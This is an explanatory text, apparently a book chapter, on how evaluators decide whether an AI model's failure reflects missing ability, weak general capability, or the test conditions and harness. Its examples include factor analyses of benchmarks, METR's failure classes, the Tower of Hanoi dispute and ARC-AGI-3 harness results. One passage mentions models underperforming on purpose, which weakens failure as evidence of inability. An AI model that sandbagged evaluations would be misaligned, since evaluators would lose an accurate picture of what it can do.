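Restarting a failed run with a stronger model assumes that models can be ranked from weaker to stronger. A model that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on most others, and researchers summarise this pattern with a general capability factor. Without the pattern, one model might write better code while another knew more history, and "stronger" would have no single meaning. Attributing a failure to overall capability depends on how much the general factor explains.

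### How to extract a general factor

The analysis begins with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Benchmarks use different units, so the analyst rescales each column until its average is 0 and its standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 1. The analyst then calculates how strongly each pair of columns correlates. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people's scores on different mental tests all correlated positively, and he proposed that a single general factor lay behind them. The simplest version of his idea, applied to AI models, is

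score = loading × general level + specific part + error

A model has the same general level on every benchmark, while the loading varies by benchmark and measures how closely scores on it follow the general level. The specific part is whatever else makes a model good or bad at a particular benchmark, such as extra training on code, and the error covers luck and badly worded questions. If a model's general level is 2 and a benchmark's loading is 0.8, the general level contributes 1.6 to the score. If the actual score is 0.9, the specific part and the error together lowered it by 0.7.

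Nobody can observe the general level directly, so the analyst estimates each benchmark's loading from the correlations between benchmarks. If the formula is right and the specific parts are unrelated, two benchmarks correlate at the product of their loadings. Three benchmarks that all correlate with one another at 0.64 would each have a loading of 0.8. The square of a loading is the share of a benchmark's variance (the spread of its scores) that comes from the general level, in this case 64%.

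Many studies instead report the first principal component, the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that this component makes no allowance for error or for anything specific to one benchmark. For the same three benchmarks, it captures (1 + 2 × 0.64)/3, or 76% of the variance, although the general level is responsible for only 64%. With many benchmarks, the component's share is close to the average correlation. A report that one component explains 80% of the variance therefore mostly means that the benchmarks correlate at about 0.8.

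### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One current measure of general capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. A model doesn't need results on all of them to be placed on the scale. When the same models have been tested on two benchmarks, comparing their scores shows which benchmark is harder, and good results on harder benchmarks raise a model's index.

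The calculation, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* outlines, uses item response theory. Educational testers developed this theory to compare students who had sat different exams. It places model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on the same scale and connects them with an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve.

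Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* includes results for GPT-5 mini, which had an index of about 142 at a medium reasoning setting. It scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, but only 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark. GPT-5 nano, with an index of about 139, scored 8% on FrontierMath. So a model can fail about four-fifths of a benchmark and still do better than a slightly less capable one, with no sign that anything in the system broke.

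The scale's units are set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at a medium setting fixed at 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same improvement as going from 85 to 100. The index is suitable for ranking models and predicting their scores, but a ten-point difference in capability has no meaning apart from those predictions.

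The index also assumes a single dimension. The calculation, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives every model one number even if models have quite different strengths, so other methods are needed to test whether one dimension is enough. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities instead, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. It also cites Epoch's own analysis, which found signs of a second dimension among the models.

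### How much one factor explains

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the benchmark scores of 77 models that are now several generations old. The first principal component of those scores was roughly an average of all the benchmarks and explained nearly 80% of the variance. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third emphasised programming. Together, the three explained about 97%.

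Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models from a public leaderboard. Scores on their 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests. A general factor combined with a smaller factor for knowledge and reading fitted the data, and the general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. A single factor alone fitted poorly, and the four separate abilities they had expected, based on a theory of human intelligence, did not fit.

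Ilić and Gignac suggest several reasons why the general factor was stronger than in people. The tests were long and gave very consistent scores, and training processes all text uniformly. Their tests were also narrow, with none for spatial ability. Three of the knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, so including all three was close to counting one test three times.

The two analyses from 2026 give similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one factor behind ten benchmarks, each with a loading above 0.76. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot and kept the 96 model configurations (models at a particular reasoning setting) with results on all 12 benchmarks. Both took their scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, so the second result is not a fully independent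 confirmation of the first.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, reached a different conclusion. They grouped 27 tasks under three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next token) and reasoning. The factors were at most moderately correlated. With only 29 models, the statistical fit was well below the usual standard, but a second method better suited to small samples gave similar factors.

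| Source | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Share explained | What the share refers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% | Total variance, largest of three factors |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% | Total variance, first component |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% | Total variance, general factor |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% | Shared variance only, largest of five factors |
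| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | Total variance, single factor |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% | Total variance, first component |

The number of factors found depends partly on the counting rule. Zhu used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random tables of the same size. The first factor explained as much variance as 9.53 of the 12 benchmarks, above its threshold of 1.79. The second explained as much as 0.91 benchmarks, below its threshold of 1.57. Kearns applied a similar rule to 4,395 models and kept five factors. Random tables show fewer accidental patterns when they have more rows, so weaker factors can pass the test. Zhu may therefore have found only one factor because the others were too weak to detect with 96 configurations.

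### What could produce the factor

All of these studies compare models with each other. A strong general factor means that models differ mainly along one dimension, but it doesn't show that a single ability inside each model produces its performance. Expensive cars tend to have both better brakes and better engines, so a factor analysis of cars would probably find "general car quality", but a mechanic would still need to check the brakes on a car that won't stop. Similarly, a general factor across models is compatible with the specialised neurons that Han and colleagues found within them.

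Expensive models probably have scale in common. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each family of models, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If more training improves arithmetic and grammar separately, the two will correlate across models even if they share no mechanisms.

Kearns tested this by removing the part of each score that the model's number of parameters could predict. The average correlation between his 19 tasks, all from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first factor's share of total variance fell from about 62% to 49%. For recent commercial models, whose sizes are mostly secret, Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The largest of three factors then fell from 74.5% to 59.6% of the shared variance, though the uncertainty was large enough that the true change could have been zero. Neither adjustment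 removes everything that could raise or lower all of a model's scores together. For example, two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much good data they learned from.

Kearns goes further and describes the dominant factor in his data as a stand-in for model size. In his preferred analysis, which includes size and uses S-shaped curves, the 72% factor disappears and the largest three explain 41%, 36% and 14%. But an analysis with the curves and without size gave almost the same percentages (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curves seem to have split the factor rather than the control for size. Size alone also poorly predicted results on tasks left out of the analysis, with an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.16 for his own capability estimates and 1.47 for estimates based on principal components. Size probably explains some of the general factor, but the benchmark scores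 contain much information that size does not.

A general factor can also appear without any general ability or common cause. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that mental tests might correlate because each one draws on many small skills and any two tests share some of them. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and each benchmark needs 80 of them, chosen at random. Any two benchmarks will share about 64 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 64/80, or 0.8. With 12 such benchmarks, the first component would explain about 82% of the variance, slightly more than Zhu found, even though every failure in this example would come from lacking particular skills.

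Burnell and colleagues mention a similar idea to explain why their three factors correlate, which is that complex tasks usually need several abilities at once. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2006, that people's abilities start out separate and help each other develop. For example, reading well makes it easier to learn history, and knowing history makes reading easier. Something like this could happen during training, but we can't distinguish it from Thomson's account or from the effect of scale by looking at correlations across finished models.

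These explanations imply different repairs. If scale drives the factor, a weak model will probably need more training of every kind. If the factor comes from overlapping skills, a few missing skills may cause failures on many benchmarks, and training on those skills could fix those failures. So a failure that matches a model's general level may still have a narrow cause.

Abilities can also diverge after training. In data from Burnell and colleagues, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, was associated with better reasoning but worse language modelling. GPT-3-ada, a small model, scored −0.51 on the language-modelling factor, while its instruction-tuned counterpart scored −4.00, the lowest of all 29 models. Their reasoning scores were almost identical (−0.57 and −0.54). Averaging over all tasks would have made this difference look like a general decline.

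### Predicting results on new tasks

Defenders of a general factor can reply that it predicts results on tasks not used to estimate it. Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent. However, they used several components and found that programming ability mattered most for agents. Their work shows that benchmark scores can predict new results, but not that a single general factor is enough to do so.

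Zhu tested more directly how well a single number predicts performance. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and customer service. Zhu left out one of these four at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A plain average of the 11 explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. This small difference was unlikely to be chance under the methods that predicted best, but it reversed under two less accurate methods based on decision trees. The largest of the three factors explained only 11% by itself, so we can't assume that the first factor in such an analysis works as a general index.

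According to the structural test, the work benchmarks did not measure a separate ability, but the predictive test showed that a single index missed something. Zhu attributes this difference to the tests' thresholds. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it accounts for a substantial amount of shared variance, whereas a consistent gain of a few hundredths is enough to improve a prediction. Three factors also predicted better than the single index on most of the other eight benchmarks, so whatever the index missed was not specific to paid work.

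An index that predicts scores well is enough to support attributing a failure to overall capability, even if there is no general ability inside the model. But the prediction has to allow for ordinary error, which in Zhu's test was about half a standard deviation for the plain average. Suppose scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 12 points and the other benchmarks predict 60% for some model. A score of 55% would be within the typical error of nearly 6 points, but a score of 40% would be worth investigating.

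General scores predict some abilities poorly. Haznitrama and colleagues gave up to ten recent models three tests that psychologists use on people. The combined result correlated strongly with ordinary benchmarks (0.86). But scores on one of the tests, Raven's matrices, in which the model completes a pattern of shapes in an image, had almost no correlation with the general average (0.09). This estimate is rough because there were so few models, but a general index would be a poor guide to which failures on that test are surprising.

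Another of their tests gives an example of what can be a specific deficit. A model has to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes it has already ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 when it received the boxes only as images, and 0.989 when it also received a text description that added no new information about the state of the game. GPT-5 could evidently play the game well, so general capability can't explain most of its failures with images. The models' scores also varied between identical runs, which no index of general capability would explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three runs of an easy image version, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

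### Calculating how many failures to expect

The formula behind the Epoch index also works for single tasks. With a slope of 1, it becomes

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Suppose the company with the leave question tests its assistant on two sets of ten tasks. The first set contains complicated pay disputes with a difficulty of 3. The second contains short questions that combine two handbook rules and have a difficulty of 0. Earlier tests put the assistant's ability at 1.5.

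| Task set | Difficulty | Probability of success | Expected successes | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay disputes | 3 | 1/(1 + e^1.5) = 0.18 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Two-rule questions | 0 | 1/(1 + e^−1.5) = 0.82 | 8.2 | 3 |

The assistant failed about as often on one set as on the other, but the failures need different explanations. Its two successes on the pay disputes match what its ability predicts, so capability attribution fits those eight failures. Its three successes on the two-rule questions are far fewer than its ability predicts. An assistant with a true success rate of 0.82 would get three or fewer right only about once in 2,000 such sets, which points to a specific deficit. The calculation doesn't show whether the retriever, the answer key or the model is at fault, but it gives the company reason to begin its repair tests with the two-rule questions.

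This result depends on the ability estimate. If the assistant's true ability were 0.5, the expected number of successes on the two-rule questions would be 6.2, and three or fewer successes would occur about 4% of the time. The result also assumes that the tasks are independent. If all ten questions need the same missing page, the failures are one failure counted several times. An evaluator who checks many sets will also find some low scores by chance. Among 40 sets at this difficulty, about one should have five or fewer successes even if nothing is wrong.

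Multiple-choice tests need a correction for guessing. Kearns gives the usual one, in which the probability of success can't fall below the chance of a lucky guess. If the pay disputes were multiple-choice questions with five options, that chance would be 0.2, and the probability of success would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.18, or about 0.35. We would then expect the assistant to get about 3.5 right, so getting two right would be slightly disappointing.

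The difficulty ratings need a source other than the assistant's own failures. Evaluators usually estimate them from other models' results, but then a weakness that all models share will look like difficulty. In experiments by Haznitrama and colleagues, people did much better on Raven's matrices as images than as text (about 81% against 44%), while the models did better on the text. If the ratings were based only on models' results, the image puzzles would be rated hard, and each new failure on them would seem expected. Comparing the ratings with human results would show that the models share a problem with images.

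The ability estimate can similarly hide a fault. If the company's earlier tests used the same broken retriever, they underestimated how well the model performs when given the right pages. The estimate of 1.5 then describes the model and retriever together, and a working retriever might have prevented some of the eight failures on pay disputes.

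## Failing a task without lacking the ability

These ability estimates come from test scores, and a model can score badly at something it is able to do. Linguists found the same problem in people. A fluent English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday", or get lost in "The letter the clerk the manager hired lost has turned up", without lacking any knowledge of English. Noam Chomsky called a speaker's knowledge of the language *competence* and the use of it *performance*. Limits on memory and attention can make performance worse than competence. By contrast, an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

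### Competence and performance in machines

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies the distinction to AI by drawing on psychology, which has long had to test subjects who can't explain what they know, such as babies. Babies stare longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall. They still drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, because they can't control their hands well.

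The same approach can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up near people don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because their vocal tracts can't make the sounds. So researchers had a human family raise a chimpanzee called Nim and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that he lacked the ability itself.

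Firestone recommends treating machines the same way. Some image classifiers confidently label certain noise patterns "crossword puzzle". This odd answer makes more sense given that they must pick from a fixed list of labels and can't answer "grey bars on a swirly background". When people also had to choose from a short list, they agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict. Other differences remain even after allowing for such constraints. Nine image networks trained to judge whether two shapes were the same or different scored at or near chance, though people find the task trivial with the same two labels to choose from.

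In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose a conditional definition of ability for language models: roughly, a model has an ability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that models are agents. They are interested in general abilities, such as being able to hit a home run, rather than being able to hit one off the next pitch, so a single success or failure doesn't settle whether a model has the ability. Failure is also weak evidence of inability when the model refuses, gives up halfway or underperforms on purpose, since it may not have been trying.

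To apply the definition, an evaluator has to choose test questions, a rule for what counts as success, and the background conditions. Spotting forged Yuan vases shows an ability to spot forged Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough. Harding and Sharadin, like Sun and colleagues, count only the weights and architecture as the model, so they treat the rule for picking each next token and any hidden instructions as background conditions. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention, and that a complex enough harness may be better described as creating a new model.

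### What one failure refutes

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis by itself, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the conditions. The same is true of capability tests. A model should pass if it has the ability, the conditions let it show the ability, and the scoring is right, so a failure shows only that at least one of these assumptions is false. In the leave question, the model can't combine the two rules, or it never received the part-time page, or the answer key is out of date.

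Even when all the assumptions hold, a capable test-taker sometimes slips. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability for AI evaluation, describes a method from educational testing that allows for this:

probability of a correct answer = 1 − s with the required skills, and g without them

Here s is the chance of failing despite having the skills, and g is the chance of passing without them. For a question that nobody could guess, g is 0. Suppose an evaluator gives even odds that a model can combine two rules, and thinks that an unreliable harness would make even a skilled model fail 40% of the time. After one failure, the probability that the model has the skill is

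(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.29

After five failures, the probability that the system has the ability falls to about 1% if the slips are independent. But the 40% might instead be the chance that a bug in the harness cuts off the handbook every time. Then all five failures could have the same cause, and the probability stays at 29% however many questions the evaluator adds, unless the harness changes.

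### Spurious and real failures

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines in 2024 that try to sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. It wants a score that reflects what the model could do after moderate further work, because a thief who stole the model, or a user with a clever prompt, might do that work. The guidelines describe three kinds of failure:

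- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. For example, a bug cuts off the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it hands in an unchecked answer with plenty of tokens left.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, or struggles to use information from earlier in its context.
- **Tradeoffs** have an easy fix for one task that may do harm on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less would cause mistakes elsewhere.

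Evaluators first work on all three kinds of failure using practice tasks. During the final test, they correct only spurious failures and any other type they decided beforehand to correct. They can repair the fault and rerun the task, patch the mistake and continue, or count the run as a success.

A bad habit is probably spurious if an attentive person without special expertise can spot it and its errors consistently run in the same direction. Under this scheme, a model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a spurious habit, while one that misjudges difficulty in both directions has a real weakness.

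These classes describe how much work a repair is expected to take, not what caused the failure. METR says that a failure can count as "real" even when it comes from the harness, if an ideal harness would take a lot of labour to build, so the label doesn't show that the model lacked the ability. METR also says that it had not confirmed by experiment that the types form natural clusters or behave as expected, and it calls its recommendations informed guesses. According to the overview METR published with the guidelines, treating too many failures as spurious overestimates the model's ability, while missing fixable ones underestimates it.

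METR later applied the scheme to 152 failed runs by an agent built on GPT-4o, classifying the most important mistake in each. It judged 78 of them spurious (51%), 68 real (45%) and 6 tradeoffs (4%). It also tried to repair one kind of mistake, in which the agent jumped to a conclusion that its reasoning didn't support. For ten failed runs, the evaluators went back to the moment of the mistake, sampled new actions until one avoided it, and let the agent continue. Four of the ten runs then succeeded.

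That is a repair test, but it is small and has no control. An agent that gets a second try from the middle of a task will sometimes succeed by luck, so the evaluators would also need to restart runs from the same points without the filter. Fixing one problem also often exposes another. In three of the six runs that still failed, the agent got stuck repeating itself, which may be fixable too.

A low score is also weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if further fixes could raise the score. METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini did not outperform the best public model it had evaluated, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

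### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, the Apple paper *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) set off the best-known argument about whether a failure showed a missing ability. The researchers tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

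The models had to list every move and could use up to 64,000 tokens. The researchers analysed 25 attempts at each size. The models did well on small towers, but their accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks and soon reached zero or nearly zero. Around the same point they started to write less reasoning, though they had tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

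Within days came a reply, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. It is a short comment, and Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. He left Claude's name off because the site that hosts the paper doesn't allow AI authors. The comment makes three main objections:

1. Long solutions run into output limits, and models know it. In someone else's replication, one stopped partway "to avoid making this too long".
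2. Another puzzle, River Crossing, included impossible cases. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no solution, yet the scorer marked every model wrong.
3. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well in under 5,000 tokens. He says that he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

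The second objection is correct and identifies a failure caused by the test. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs.

The first objection doesn't fit the numbers. The third column below uses Lawsen's estimate of about 10 tokens per move. For comparison, the last column assumes a model that solves 95% of 5-disk towers and has the same error rate per move on larger ones.

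| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Expected success at a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 95% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 81% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 66% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 18% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 0.1% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | almost 0 |

The final list alone would exceed 64,000 tokens only with 13 or more disks, and the collapse came at far fewer. Lawsen originally placed the limit close to the observed collapse because he assumed that models rewrite the whole list at each step of their reasoning. After readers pointed out that models don't do this, he corrected his analysis and argued instead that the models chose to stop early.

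Shojaee and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper, where they excluded towers of more than 12 disks and reported where the first mistake occurred. With 8 disks it came at around move 40 of 255, and with 10 disks it usually came within the first 100 of about 1,000 moves. Saving space does not explain an illegal move at step 40. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a run with such an error was a genuine try, but a run that ends with a statement that the rest would be too long was not. Counting the two kinds of run separately would show how much of the collapse each explains.

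Chance is another possible explanation. One wrong move spoils the whole solution, so accuracy would fall on taller towers even if the error rate per move stayed constant. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks, and the solutions it explored were almost never right with 8. A constant error rate would give roughly the 66% in the table. The model must have made more mistakes per move as the tower grew, which looks more like a limit on the model than like chance. The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most likely token, to remove random variation. It still collapsed at 8 disks, while with ordinary sampling it solved 18.2% of 8-disk towers and collapsed at 9.

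The Apple researchers reply that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing a program for 15 disks may show recall rather than problem-solving. They compare it to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and is testing something else. This is a fair reply to Lawsen, but it also weakens their own conclusion. If the models knew the method, and having it in the prompt didn't help, then the Tower of Hanoi mainly tested whether they could carry out a long procedure without mistakes, which is a useful ability but narrower than "reasoning". Few people could recite 255 moves without a mistake either, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against scoring machines by an inflated idea of human competence.

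Two later experiments changed the test conditions. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, with each prompt starting from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks, over ten trials per size, so long outputs can't have been the main problem. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from 4 disks.

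On River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, which has very few valid solutions. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the failures on this puzzle in the Apple experiments resulted from the impossible cases. Those cases can't explain all the failures, because the models Apple tested were already failing with three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been better at the puzzle than those models.

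In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) connected models to a software version of the Tower of Hanoi that tracked the disks, showed the new position after each move and blocked illegal moves. The models' performance collapsed at smaller towers than when they wrote the whole list of moves at once, because they kept returning to positions they had already visited. A single illegal move couldn't ruin a run, and the models didn't have to keep track of the disks, so this result is the clearest sign of weak planning. The evidence is still thin, because the experiment covered only two models, in their standard versions without long reasoning, with one run per setting.

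The finding that the models fail on tall towers has held up through these exchanges, but the length explanation has not, and part of the River Crossing result came from an error in the test. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones have replaced them, so none of this shows how well current models can do on the same puzzles.

### Which aids should count

Evaluators are often right to blame a failure on the test conditions. But if they may always name one more condition that might have held the model back, no result can show that the model lacks an ability. By the same reasoning, no one could conclude that a pocket calculator can't write sonnets, because there might be a sequence of keys that no one has tried.

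Anyone who blames a failure on a test condition should say which condition and what change would make the failure disappear. If the failure remains after that change, the condition doesn't explain it. For example, shorter outputs didn't help with the 8-disk Tower of Hanoi, so output length doesn't explain that failure.

The change must also be fair. As in a repair test, the aid must not supply the ability being tested. A good check is to give the same aid to a system that clearly lacks that ability. If someone adds "multiply 22 by four-fifths and round up" to the leave question, even a model that can't combine two rules will answer 18, so the hint is unfair. If someone adds only the missing handbook page, such a model will still fail, so the page is a fair aid.

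The same aid can be fair for one ability and not for another:

| Aid | Fair when testing whether the model can | Unfair when testing whether it can |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm in the prompt | carry out the steps | find the method |
| The position after each move | plan the moves | keep track of the disks |
| Running a program it wrote | solve the puzzle by any means | carry out the steps itself |
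| The next correct move | – | do any of these |

Evaluators should choose the aids before the final test and use the same ones on every task. Someone who tries a hundred prompts on a failed question and keeps the one that produces the right answer is using the answer key to choose the prompt. METR guards against this by using practice tasks. However, its option of counting a spurious failure as a success seems too generous, because in its own results with GPT-4o, six of the ten runs failed again after the evaluators had removed the mistake. Rerunning the task is much safer than assuming it would have succeeded.

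Further training is the hardest aid to judge, because it can reveal an ability or create one. Firestone describes image networks that classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. After training on pictures in which texture didn't indicate the object, they went by shape and answered "cat". He infers that they could already use shape but had no need to before, though the training may equally have taught them to. If a little training improves many kinds of task it didn't cover, that suggests the ability was already there. If it takes a lot of training and only similar tasks improve, the model probably learned something new. Evaluators can at least set the amount of training beforehand.

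Whether a test is fair also depends on what the result is for. The company's staff will use the assistant with its search tool, so it makes sense to test it with that tool. A safety tester has to allow for more than the intended setup, including fine-tuning if someone could steal the model.

With limits like these, an evaluator can still say that a model lacks an ability, as long as the claim includes the conditions. The Apple experiments are good evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet can't reliably list the moves for 8 disks within 64,000 tokens, but they don't support the broader claim that it can't reason.

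## Separating the model from the software around it

Most of the help an evaluator can give a model comes through the harness, so the same model can score very differently in two harnesses. This happened recently on a set of puzzle games.

### The ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. At least two people without special training have solved each game. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

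ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays to explain why OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 only 0.18%. The reviewers wrote a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. In the most common failure, a model noticed what an action did but didn't turn that into a rule for winning. In one game, Opus 4.7 worked out within six steps that one action turned a bucket and another poured paint, but it never combined them to copy the target picture. Models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Breakout. They sometimes passed a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game with a wrong theory of what a click did, then got stuck on the second because it kept that theory.

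All these explanations place the fault in the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) placed much of the fault in the harness, the software around the model. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages (rolling truncation).

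OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, which means summarising a long conversation and continuing from the summary. With this version, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

This is a repair test on the harness, and it is fair because neither setting tells the model anything about the games. But the company was testing its own model, and it reported a score only for the two changes together. The model was also newer than the two in ARC Prize's review. In that review, GPT-5.5 often named the right idea and then moved on to others, which could happen if it forgot its reasoning after every move. Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for Opus 4.7's theory of the click, because that theory lasted from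 one level to the next. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is also indirect, because the default tests did not return its reasoning and the reviewers had to use a separate run that asked for more explanation.

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses and published both results on launch day. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed, which for Astra means keeping its reasoning between requests and using compaction. The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%, but they came from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* allow a comparison at the same setting:

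| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Reasoning effort matters a lot in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter. A model that loses its earlier reasoning probably has to redo it before each move, so a larger allowance helps. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. With no reasoning allowance, it may have written more of its reasoning in the notes, which the harness keeps, but this is a guess.

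Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness would, on its own, have suggested that it was still well short of mastering these games, but its 99.9% with the Provider Adapter shows that it was not. Many reports compared that 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 54.9 points higher than Sol in that same harness, so the model mattered a great deal too.

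According to The Decoder, ARC Prize started with a single harness because it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model and not that of the people who build a system for a particular task. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize also argues that a common interface allows a fair comparison between developers, and that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it decides to keep.

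OpenAI replies that it trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained, so tests should use the same settings. These settings work for any long task, so the objection to hand-crafted harnesses doesn't apply to them. ARC Prize is right that scores are hard to compare if every developer uses its own harness, but a common harness isn't neutral if it discards something that only some models have learned to rely on. OpenAI's argument is stronger for deciding whether a failure shows a lack of ability, because a model that succeeds with a fair aid has the ability. ARC Prize now plans to report both scores.

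Other harnesses are further from testing the model alone. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) scores that model at 30.16%, and NVIDIA claims 100% with the same model inside its own agent system. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it execute code, and Astra wrote search programs and planners for each game. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

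### The crossed design

Comparing one model in two harnesses shows what the harness does for that model. To find out how much of a score comes from the model, the harness or the match between them, an evaluator can use a crossed design, in which every model runs in every harness. Each score is then the sum of four parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction

The model effect is a model's average over all harnesses minus the overall mean. Likewise, the harness effect is a harness's average over all models minus the overall mean. The interaction is how much better or worse a model-harness pair does than the sum of the overall mean and these two effects.

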